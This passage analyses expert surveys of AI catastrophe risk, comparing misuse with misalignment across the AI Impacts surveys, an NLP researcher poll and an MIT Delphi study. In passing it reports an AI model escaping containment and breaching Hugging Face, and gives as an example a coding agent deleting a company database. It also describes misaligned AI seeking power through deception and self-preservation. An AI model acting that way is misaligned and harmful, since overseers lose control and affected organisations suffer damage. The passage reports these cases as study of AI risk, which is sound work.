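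The medians are the least informative comparison, even though one is double the other. Grace (2022) called the higher median for control "weirdly more" and suggested that the true middle might lie close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The 2023 results fit that suggestion, because a 4-point difference in the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was enough to double the median. That share was 47% for any cause, so the median was 5%, and 51% for control, so the median was 10%.

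Respondents read the same description of the outcome in both versions, but Grace's post called it "x-risk" for one and "extinction" for the other. One reader of the post took x-risk to be the broader category, and so at first saw nothing odd in the result.

If chance doesn't explain the difference, the wording probably does. AI Impacts mentions the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. "Human inability to control" AI fits a story most people know from films, whereas "future AI advances" brings no particular story to mind. Specifying a cause can't make an event more probable, but it may make the event easier to imagine.

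Some respondents may also have misread the control version. It is a long sentence, and a hurried reader could take it to mean "*If* humans can't control AI, how likely is extinction?" Someone who made this mistake, and who saw a 20% chance of losing control and a 50% chance of extinction if that happened, would have answered 50% instead of 10%. If only a tenth of the group answered 50% by mistake and the others averaged 16.2%, the mean would be about 19.6%, close to the real one. But AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, which should have caught the most common misunderstandings.

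The published results can't separate a vivid cause from a misreading. Either way the effect is modest, at about 3 points on the mean.

It does, however, weaken an argument AI Impacts makes by combining the versions. According to its FAQ, if one group puts the risk at 5% or more for all time, another for the next century, and a third for loss of control alone, then the typical researcher must put the total risk at 5% or more. By the same reasoning, the loss-of-control group's median of 10% would mean that the typical researcher puts the total risk at 10% or more. But researchers who gave the total directly had a median of 5%. That direct answer still supports the claim of "at least 5%", while the loss-of-control version adds little support.

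### The format of the answer

A fourth question changed the answers more than any of the three versions did. Everyone in the survey had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

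The mean of these answers was 7 points lower than the mean of the any-cause answers. If anything, it should have been higher, because respondents could assume very capable AI and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. One likely reason is that the five boxes reminded respondents of the good outcomes, and they had to take every point they gave to disaster from another box. Some respondents may also think that permanent disempowerment needn't be extremely bad, for example if the AI systems in charge treated people well.

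The apparent trend also depends on the question format. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment from any cause rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. A journalist could have reported either that AI researchers' fear of catastrophe had dropped by about a third or that it had barely changed.

### The missing question about misuse

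None of the four questions mentions people who use AI to do harm, so the answers don't measure the gap between agreement on misuse and agreement on misalignment at this level of severity. Subtracting the control answers from the any-cause answers doesn't isolate misuse either. The result is negative, which means the answers are inconsistent, and even consistent answers would leave a remainder that mixes misuse with structural causes.

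The control version isn't purely about misalignment either. A respondent could read "human inability to control" AI as society's failure to keep powerful systems away from terrorists, which would include some misuse. On the other hand, "disempowerment of the human species" fits a takeover by AI better than a permanent dictatorship, because a dictator is also human, so someone who mainly feared AI-backed tyranny might have given a low number.

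AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear which outcomes respondents had in mind. Some respondents mentioned disasters other than extinction in their written comments. The FAQ adds that the word "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

AI Impacts could have made the missing comparison by giving another random group a version of the question that replaced the words about inability to control with "people's deliberate misuse of future advanced AI systems". With about 660 people in each group, a difference of more than 5 or 6 percentage points in the share who answered at least 10% would have been unlikely to arise by chance.

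### "Decisions made by AI"

An older survey came closer to the subject of misuse, but only because some respondents disliked its wording. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They analyzed answers from 327 researchers, about 5% of those who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years.

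Respondents were asked whether it was plausible that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could cause a disaster this century at least as severe as "an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed. Respondents could also call a statement ill-posed, say that they knew too little or decline to answer. Fewer than 20% did so on any statement, so at least 29% of all answers to this one were in agreement.

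Many people criticized the statement in their comments. Some found "all-out nuclear war" far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. That is reasonable for negative impacts in general, but the comments don't show that 36% is too low for the statement's catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.

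Others objected to the word "decisions". They argued that AI systems have no agency, and that anything we call an AI's decision results from human decisions about training data, design, testing and where to use the system. A researcher with this view could reject the statement and still expect somebody to use AI to kill millions of people.

Michael and colleagues don't mention any comments about misuse when they discuss the statement, so we can only infer whether including it would have changed the answers. If the statement had covered catastrophes caused by AI systems "or by people using them", the share who agreed would probably have risen. Anyone with consistent views would find this version at least as plausible as the original, and those who objected to "decisions" would have had less reason to disagree. But nobody knows how much the share would have risen, and the AI Impacts results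 show that a broader question doesn't always get higher answers.

Two other results from the survey don't measure agreement that AI misuse could cause a catastrophe. First, 59% agreed that it is unethical to build and release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. Subtracting 36% from that figure would give a difference of 23 points, but it would compare a moral judgment about researchers with a forecast of mass death. Second, 73% agreed that automation could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That question had the same format and covered the same period as the one about catastrophe, so the low figure for catastrophe wasn't due to a general reluctance to call huge effects plausible. But a change that large could be good or bad, and it wouldn't require anyone to misuse AI.

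"Plausible" is also a vague word, so two researchers who both put the chance of a nuclear-scale catastrophe at 5% could still give opposite answers.

### Lightning strikes and one-in-a-million answers

The largest recorded wording effect in this area comes from members of the public. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Some first saw the odds of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, their estimates were lower than those of people who got an ordinary question by a factor of almost a million, which would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

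The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, and both changes tend to lower the answers. People who have just read the odds of a lightning strike will look for a number of similar size, and the "1 in X" format makes tiny probabilities easy to write. An ordinary percentage question tends to raise the answers, because it encourages whole numbers between 0 and 100. The lower answers therefore aren't necessarily closer to what respondents believe.

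Would AI researchers react in the same way? Grace and colleagues accept that they might, but think that their technical knowledge and training in mathematics may protect them to some extent. The FAQ gives further reasons for doubt. A researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001% would presumably round it to 0% or 1% and not to 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or much more, and it's hard to believe that they all meant some minute fraction of a percent. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable machines, and had presumably met other examples of rare events, gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. (People may also think a lot about the subject *because* they are worried.)

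These arguments make a millionfold drop in experts' estimates unlikely, but wording could still affect their answers. It affected the same researchers' predictions of when machines would outperform people at every task. Half of them gave the year by which this would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. The first group's combined forecast put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Other changes in wording had no visible effect. When AI Impacts added work on biased models to its examples of safety research, respondents were no more or less likely to want such research prioritized. A fair guess is that a lightning-style prompt would lower experts' estimates of extinction, perhaps severalfold, but nobody seems to have tried it on a large group of AI researchers.

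If a change in wording scales the estimates for both risks equally, it changes the difference between them but not their ratio. Suppose researchers put the chance of extinction at 6% through misuse and 3% through loss of control, a gap of 3 percentage points. If a new format divides both answers by a thousand, the gap shrinks to 0.003 points, although researchers still consider misuse twice as likely. The share who give at least 10% would fall to almost nothing for both risks. Ratios are therefore safer than differences for comparing very small probabilities, provided that the same people answer both questions in the same format.

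### Cause and severity

Writers who describe the gap often compare concern about misinformation with the probability of extinction, but the size of that gap depends on which probability they choose as the cut-off. In the 2023 survey, 86% of researchers thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, a gap of 48 points. With an equally reasonable cut-off of 5%, the second figure rises to 58%, and the same answers give a gap of 28 points.

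Even a perfect cut-off wouldn't fix the comparison, because the two questions differ in severity as well as in cause. Suppose that researchers rated everything on one scale. Let *a* be the share concerned about misinformation, *b* the share concerned about extinction through misuse, and *d* the share concerned about extinction through loss of control. Then

a − d = (a − b) + (b − d)

The first bracket is the effect of severity, since both of its items are misuse. The second is the gap between misuse and loss of control when both end in extinction. If *a* is 86%, *d* is 45% and *b* is 50%, then 36 of the 41 points come from severity and 5 from the cause. If *b* is 80% instead, 6 points come from severity and 35 from the cause. These numbers are invented because none of these surveys measured *b*.

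## What happens when experts rate every risk against the same definition of catastrophe?

Saeri and colleagues partly separated cause from severity by asking experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, using one definition of "catastrophic" for all of them. On average, experts put the chance at 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks and at about 17% for misalignment. This gap of about 4 percentage points is a difference in estimated probability, so it can't be compared directly with the gaps between endorsement shares in the 2023 concern ratings.

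### How the study worked

This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their ratings after seeing each other's ratings and reasons. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. From the second round on, experts saw charts of everyone's earlier answers, along with written comments and summaries of those comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

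The list of 24 risks comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which sorted the risks in 43 earlier classifications. Delphi panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities, 24% at other research organizations and 4% at companies building the most advanced AI. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel also included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from banks and other large firms. The panelists work on AI's risks, whereas the surveys by Grace and O'Donovan went mainly to people who build or use AI systems.

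For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more |

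The scale also covered eight other kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and to democracy, where global democratic collapse counted as catastrophic. An expert who expected misalignment to cause little trouble but saw some chance of disaster might put 60 points on "minor", 30 on "substantial" and 10 on "catastrophic". The published probability of catastrophe is the average number of points experts put on "catastrophic".

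Experts rated every risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

### The gap at one threshold

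The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, plus misalignment. The categories in the second column apply this report's definitions.

| Risk | Category | Experts in the field | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse, misalignment or accident | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
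| Power centralization | Structural | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | Shown only in a chart | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | Present harm | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The text of the paper doesn't give misalignment's figure under business as usual, but it reports that mitigations would lower the figure by 8 points to 9%. That implies a starting figure of about 17%, or between 16% and 18% allowing for rounding. The gap between weapons and misalignment is therefore 3 to 5 points under business as usual, and it is about 3 points with mitigations. Experts apparently thought that affordable safeguards would remove a little under half of either risk.

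A gap of 4 points is too small to rank the two risks firmly. The interval for weapons runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the other risk's 17%. But overlap alone doesn't show whether the two estimates differ, so it's worth estimating the uncertainty in the gap itself.

The interval for weapons implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the answers on misalignment varied about as much as those on weapons or dangerous capabilities, its standard error is about 2.5 points, because more people rated it. Treating the two groups as separate samples, the standard error of the gap is

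√(3.2² + 2.5²) ≈ 4.1 points

The gap is about one standard error, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between misalignment being 4 points more likely and weapons being 12 points more likely. Some people rated both risks, which probably makes the comparison more precise. But even if all 84 weapons experts had also rated misalignment, and their two answers were strongly correlated (0.7), the gap would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

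Another problem with using separate groups is that people may choose a field because they consider its dangers real. If the 147 experts who didn't claim expertise in misalignment had put its chance of catastrophe at 8%, the average for the whole panel would be about 12%, not 17%. If the 188 experts outside weapons and cyberattacks had also put the chance for that risk at 18%, its panel average would be about 19%, and the gap would grow to 7 points. With different guesses, the gap could shrink or change sign. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could recalculate the gap using only the experts who rated both risks. This would compare ratings from the same people, but only those who claim expertise in both.

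The panel as a whole was also not a random sample. The organizers invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 panelists came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts. That worry could easily have raised both probabilities, but it would affect the gap between them only if it raised one more than the other.

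### Misalignment above false information

In the 2023 concern ratings, false information ranked first and the misaligned catastrophe seventh. The Delphi experts gave misalignment the higher probability of catastrophe, by about 4 points. The order may reverse when experts judge both risks at the same severity, but these two results don't establish that.

That conclusion would be too strong, because the figure for misalignment lies inside the interval for false information, and the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors by the same rough method as before. "False information" also covers different things in the two surveys. The 2023 scenario mentioned deepfakes, which people usually make on purpose. The Delphi category covers AI systems that "inadvertently" generate or spread falsehoods, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice. Deliberate propaganda falls under a separate Delphi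 category, "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale".

The order also depends on how much of the severity scale one uses. False information had an average severity of 3.44 out of 5, which put it among the top five risks. Misalignment didn't make the top five, so its average was no higher than that. A risk can have a greater chance of catastrophe and still be less severe on average, as these invented answers show:

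| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 1% | 15% | 36% | 35% | 13% | 3.44 |
| Misalignment | 8% | 18% | 30% | 27% | 17% | 3.27 |

In this example, experts are nearly certain that false information will do real damage, but think misalignment might do almost none or be disastrous. Someone would choose false information if asked which risk will do noticeable harm by 2030, but misalignment if trying to prevent the worst outcomes. The surveys may therefore disagree less than their rankings suggest, because "concern" in 2023 could refer to either kind of danger.

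### The three top concerns

Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to choose up to three top concerns for the next five years from the whole list, including risks outside their field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Power centralization followed with 23.5%, then disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts) and dangerous capabilities each had 21.6%.

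Misalignment wasn't among these five. The paper shows the share of experts who put it in their top three only as a bar in a chart, but that share can't be above 21.6%, so weapons and cyberattacks lead it by at least 5 points. By the agreement formula, two panel members would give the same answer about 61% of the time on whether weapons belong in their top three, and at least 66% of the time on misalignment, even though fewer experts chose it.

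Disinformation and the loss of consensus reality are closer to the 2023 deepfake scenario than the Delphi's "false information" category is. Both ranked high on concern, but neither was among the five most severe risks. This fits the idea that asking about "concern" favors harms to public debate, no matter which experts are asked.

The two Delphi rankings could differ for several reasons. Only experts who claimed knowledge of a risk rated its severity, but anyone on the panel could name it as a top concern, including people from other fields who may know it mainly from the news. The question about concerns also asked about "causing harm" and didn't mention catastrophe, so an expert could reasonably vote for a danger that is almost certain but would kill nobody. And each expert had only three votes, but could give many risks a high probability of catastrophe.

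The list also split votes among related risks. A person worried about runaway AI could choose misalignment, dangerous capabilities, loss of human agency or "multi-agent risks", which arise when many AI systems interact. One expert described one choice as "ineffective alignment of AI with human values" but gave it the number for multi-agent risks. Votes from people worried about misuse were also split, among weapons, disinformation and fraud. If we merge misalignment with dangerous capabilities, the combined share is between 21.6% and 43.2%, depending on how many people chose misalignment and how many chose both. That could be well above the share for weapons or slightly below it.

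### One box for very different catastrophes

The catastrophic level has only a minimum, set at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and it also includes an "existential threat to humanity". An expert who fears that misaligned AI will kill everyone and one who fears an expensive wave of cybercrime both assign their points to this level.

The thresholds for different kinds of harm aren't equivalent either. The definition counts a million deaths and $100 billion in losses as equally bad, or $100,000 per death, and few people would agree. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after testers pointed out that some risks already do more damage than that. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe"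 and too small for "catastrophic".

These details matter most for misuse, because cybercrime can reach the financial threshold through many ordinary thefts. One expert wrote that cyberattacks "already cause more economic damage per year than the catastrophic rating", which the expert put at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. On that reading, a catastrophe requires no new kind of attack, and the correct answer is close to 100%.

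Most weapons experts can't have read the scale this way, or the average would have been far above 21%. But a handful could have created the gap. If five of the 84 answered 100% because of ordinary cybercrime and the other 79 averaged 16%, the overall average would be 21%. Without those five, the average for weapons and cyberattacks would be slightly below the average for misalignment. The published comments don't show how many people reasoned like this.

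The estimates may also have been too high for every risk. Even with mitigations, experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, including exposure to toxic content such as hate speech. One expert called a catastrophe from toxic content alone "unlikely" but still gave it a small probability. Many people asked to divide 100 points among five boxes will put a few in each out of caution. If that habit added 5 points to every risk, the real figures would be 16% for weapons and 12% for misalignment. The gap would still be 4 points, but misuse would be a third more likely than misalignment instead of a quarter more likely.

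### Where one category ends and another begins

Experts gave "dangerous capabilities" the highest probability of catastrophe, and the category fits both misuse and misalignment. It covers AI with abilities such as deception, cyberattack and weapons design, which may cause mass harm because of malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunctions. MIT Sloan adds centralization of power as another way such abilities could do harm. Misuse leads misalignment by 4.5 points if the category counts as misuse, but trails by 0.5 points if it counts as misalignment and is compared with weapons and cyberattacks.

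Saeri and colleagues put harm that requires a person to wield AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks, and harm that could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident under dangerous capabilities. The experts' comments didn't always fit this division. Under dangerous capabilities, one expert cited casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which is plainly a case of people using AI as a weapon. Another wrote about biology models that could help people make weapons. A third worried about systems capable of "autonomous or high-impact actions", which is closer to loss of control.

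The misalignment category overlaps with the dangerous capabilities category because its definition includes AI that uses "dangerous capabilities such as manipulation, deception, or situational awareness" to seek power. The "false information" category covers only inadvertent falsehoods, but one expert justified a high rating for it by citing the cost of scams, which appear separately on the list as a form of misuse.

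The paper is inconsistent about whether the categories are meant to overlap. According to the supplement, the team chose this list partly because its categories were designed to be mutually exclusive. But Slattery and colleagues put each risk in its most relevant category "rather than treating them as mutually exclusive", according to a footnote in the main text.

Overlap between risk categories can make experts appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose two people both expect an AI system to break into a power grid by 2030 without anybody telling it to. One files this under misalignment and the other under dangerous capabilities. Their ratings for misalignment will be far apart, even though they predict the same event. Overlap can also hide disagreement, as when two people both give dangerous capabilities 20% but one is thinking of terrorists and the other of rogue AI.

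After the experts had finished, news came out that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the study's results a week later. The incident could count as misalignment, a dangerous capability or a security failure, and it might have raised the experts' ratings for any of the three if the survey had come later.

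The misalignment category's name, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", may have lowered its ratings. Some experts objected that AI has no goals of its own, and one attributed the harm to human values "imprinted into the model". Another replied that this was too literal, arguing that a coding agent that deletes a company's database as a step in a larger task is pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people wanted, whether or not it has anything like human intentions. Experts who disagreed about the word "goals" could still have expected the same accidents.

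### How far apart the experts were

An average probability doesn't measure agreement. The average is 17% if every expert gives misalignment a 17% chance of catastrophe, but also if 17 experts in a hundred are certain of catastrophe and the other 83 are certain there won't be one. The interactive charts in MIT's *Delphi findings* show how the points were spread across the five levels, but they pool everybody's answers, so readers can't tell whether the experts disagree with each other or are each unsure.

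Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement in words. They found that most average ratings were close to "substantial", but that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. Experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralization and the welfare of AI systems, which have no historical record, than about some risks that have one, such as cybercrime. This supports the usual claim that experts are more divided about misalignment than about misuse.

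The published intervals suggest a less tidy picture. An interval is wider when fewer people answer or when their answers differ more, so we can work backward from its width to the approximate standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers lie from the average:

standard deviation ≈ (width of interval ÷ 3.92) × √(number of experts)

| Risk | Average probability | Approximate standard deviation |
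|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 29 points |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 29 points |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 27 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 20 points |
| False information | 12.8% | 20 points |

Assuming that everyone who claimed expertise in a risk also rated it, these estimates show that experts disagreed about weapons and cyberattacks at least as much as about dangerous capabilities and power centralization, two of the risks that the paper singles out as disputed. A standard deviation of 29 points is very large for an average of 21%. It is about what you would get if a third of the experts had said 63% and the rest had said 0%. The cybercrime comment suggests that the spread may arise partly because people who count ordinary losses answer far higher than people who imagine a bioweapon.

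The same calculation for misalignment requires its interval. Even without it, the average of 17% means the standard deviation can't exceed about 38 points, which would occur only if every expert answered either 0% or 100%. Experts may well have been more divided about misalignment than about weapons, but not by an enormous margin. They certainly didn't agree about misuse at this level of severity.

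The comments suggest that experts disagreed about misalignment and misuse in different ways. On misalignment, they argued about whether the danger exists. One expected that by 2030 AI would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, enough for a misaligned system to mount sustained attacks on infrastructure. Another doubted that any current AI tool was advanced enough to form its own goals. In the published comments on weapons and cyberattacks, experts assumed that attackers use AI. Even the expert who thought cyberattacks would be catastrophic expected them to be "likely recoverable if we prepare".

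Experts agreed much more about who should deal with these risks than about how severe they are. The study counted responsibility ratings as a consensus when at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale. It had no numerical test of consensus for severity. For most risks, the panel reached consensus that developers of general-purpose AI bear high or primary responsibility. Saeri and colleagues report that this was especially true of malicious use and of AI system safety, the group of risks that includes misalignment.

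## Would other respondents give a different gap?

The Delphi panelists rated AI risks in three different months, which most people wouldn't take the time to do. Even the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which took about 15 minutes, got answers from only 15% of the researchers it reached. The other 85% may see misuse and misalignment differently, and so may groups that AI Impacts never invited, such as security officials.

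### The 85% who did not answer

AI Impacts tried to get people to answer for reasons unrelated to their opinions. It offered the $50, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The response rate was 15%, which is below the median of 26% in an analysis of 199 surveys that AI Impacts cites, but above the rate of about 10% that the analysis led it to expect for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

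A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who skip it hold different views from those who answer. If the 15% who responded had been picked at random, their answers would closely match everyone else's. So it matters whether opinions about AI influenced people's decision to respond.

Few people can have refused to take part because of the questions. According to AI Impacts, about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. With 2,778 respondents, that is roughly 490 people, or 3% of the nearly 16,000 who didn't take part. Those people could see only the first three pages without answering something, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

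Of the non-respondents, 97% never saw the questions, so AI Impacts looked up available information about many of them. Most groups had responded at similar rates, but women responded at 66% of the overall rate and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84%. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as others, and the share of industry staff among respondents was 61% of their share among non-respondents.

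These imbalances distort the gap only if it is different in the underrepresented groups. Suppose a quarter of respondents worked in industry, so that about 41% of non-respondents did. Even if the gap were 20 points narrower in industry than elsewhere, the gap for all the researchers would be less than 3 points narrower than the survey's gap. The shortage of women among respondents matters less, because women make up only about one in ten of these researchers. If their gap differed from men's by 20 points, correcting the imbalance would change the overall gap by less than 1 point.

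Comparisons like these can't reveal differences of opinion between people with the same recorded characteristics. Two professors of the same age, sex and citation count may differ in how interesting they find talk of runaway AI, and that could determine which of them answers the survey.

### Why a gap can survive when the levels are wrong

Non-response can bias two percentages without biasing the gap between them. In the 2023 survey, 73% of respondents were concerned about dangerous groups. Assume that 50% were concerned about a misaligned catastrophe, and that worried people were more likely to answer, so that both shares are 20 points lower among non-respondents, at 53% and 30%. The shares for all the researchers are then 56% and 33%. The survey has overstated each kind of concern by 17 points, but the gap is still 23 points.

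Let r be the response rate. Write p for the share concerned about misuse and q for the share concerned about misalignment, with a subscript R for respondents and N for non-respondents. The survey overstates concern about misuse by

(1 − r)(p_R − p_N)

and it overstates the gap by

(1 − r)[(p_R − p_N) − (q_R − q_N)]

If respondents are more worried than others about both risks by the same amount, the two differences in the square brackets cancel, but they don't if respondents differ from others on only one risk. For example, if people fascinated by misalignment are more likely to respond but are no more worried than others about terrorists, the full bias in q carries over to the gap.

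Even with perfect cancellation, the claim that experts *agree* more about misuse could still be wrong, because agreement depends on the shares themselves as well as the gap between them. By the formula given earlier, two randomly chosen respondents in this example would give the same answer 61% of the time about misuse and 50% of the time about misalignment. In the whole population, with shares of 56% and 33%, the figures are 51% and 56%. The gap between the shares is the same, but experts in the whole population agree more about misalignment, because most of them aren't very concerned about it.

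### How different the others would have to be

The gap for all the researchers is an average of the two groups' gaps, weighted by their size. If respondents have a gap of 20 points and non-respondents have a gap of g, the true gap is

0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × g

The gap for respondents and non-respondents combined would be zero if non-respondents were, on average, about 3.5 points more concerned about misalignment than about misuse, because 0.15 × 20 ≈ 0.85 × 3.5.

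A gap of 3.5 points is small, but respondents lean the other way by 20 points, so the two groups would have to differ by 23.5 points to meet that condition. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps. In it, 2 and 40 points are the smallest and largest possible values of dangerous groups minus a misaligned catastrophe, and 53 points is the largest possible gap between false information and a misaligned catastrophe.

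| Gap among respondents | Gap among non-respondents that would cancel it | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 points | −3.5 | 23.5 |
| 40 points | −7.1 | 47.1 |
| 53 points | −9.4 | 62.4 |

A gap of 2 points is very weak evidence because a trivial difference between the groups would erase it, but it would be very hard to attribute a gap of 40 or 53 points to differences between the groups.

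With a 15% response rate, a 20-point gap in the survey is compatible with a true gap anywhere from −82 to +88 points if we assume nothing about non-respondents. A gap of about −3.5 points among non-respondents would cancel the survey's gap, compared with −20 points if half of the researchers had answered. The case for a positive gap therefore has to rest on reasons to think that respondents and non-respondents are similar, or that any bias runs in a particular direction.

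### Which way the bias probably runs

Most critics of the survey think it makes researchers look too worried about extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, three researchers describe how they responded to the invitation to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some told respondents to assume machines would outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without naming a mechanism and, he thought, distracted from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the emailed invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers.

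Only Dietterich's reason would cause the bias alleged in the article's title. AI Impacts replies that people like him exist but are probably few. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents skipped the survey because of their views, and Grace thinks even that is unlikely. Invitations with different logos and affiliations also got similar response rates, which is some evidence that few people based their decision on who was asking.

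Suppose the 10% figure is right, and these people worry a lot about misuse and hardly at all about misalignment, with a gap of 60 points. If other non-respondents resemble respondents, whose gap is 20 points, then the true gap is 23.4 points. So if the critics are right, the survey understates the gap. They are objecting to the reported level of concern about extinction, which gives no reason to doubt that researchers worry more about misuse.

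The opposite worry is that AI safety researchers were especially keen to answer, which would also make the survey understate the gap. Grace thinks they probably were, but that they were too few to matter much. Judging by the share who called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest, at most 10.3% of respondents were safety specialists. If that many were specialists, and they were twice as likely as others to respond and had a gap of −20 points while everyone else had one of 25, the survey would show a gap of about 20 points. Correcting for their higher response rate would raise it to about 23.

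Mitchell guesses that such surveys attract junior people, who have less email and are keener to be heard. The lower response rate among highly cited authors supports her guess, but nobody has shown that the gap is wider or narrower among senior researchers. She also points out that AI Impacts didn't invite authors from the main conferences on AI ethics, an omission that a higher response rate wouldn't fix. Researchers at those conferences study discrimination and similar harms, so including them would presumably have raised the share concerned about bias and widened the gap between present harms and misalignment. When AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six, authors from the added venues held similar opinions to the rest, but all six venues were technical.

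A 20-point gap would shrink to zero only if a large number of non-respondents worried more about misalignment than about misuse. Staff at the most advanced AI companies might be such people, since they are busy and often alarmed, but they can't make up most of the 16,000. Non-response could easily change the gap by a few points, but it probably didn't create a gap of 20 points or more.

### People who had already thought about it

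Respondents who had thought a lot about very capable machines gave extinction a higher median probability than those who had thought little about them (9% against 5%). This may be because the arguments for worrying are good but unfamiliar, and researchers become more concerned when they learn them. It could also be self-selection, with people who are already worried reading about the subject while people who find it silly don't.

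The distinction matters when deciding whose opinions to count. If knowledge raises concern, the views of the better-informed minority show where the rest of the field would end up after more reading, but if self-selection explains the minority's concern, they show only what people who like the subject think of it. AI Impacts uses the same data to make the narrower argument that enthusiasts can't have produced the headline figure, since respondents who had at most discussed the subject a few times gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group.

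Neither median is about misuse. Someone who has thought hard about very capable machines may also have thought about what a dictator could do with one. Concern about misuse and concern about misalignment might then rise by similar amounts, leaving the gap unchanged.

Severin Field looked at familiarity more closely in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at one large machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. The respondents rated how well they knew several technical terms, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that intelligent systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. Russell's argument in the 2023 survey relied on this idea.

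The paper's abstract says that only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The other 63% had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it, so most of these experts were unfamiliar with a basic concept in the field whose conclusions they were judging.

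Experts who knew the safety literature were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the relationships were weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

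Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The correlations are just as consistent with self-selection, because a researcher who thinks AI will never have goals has little reason to learn the vocabulary of people who think it will.

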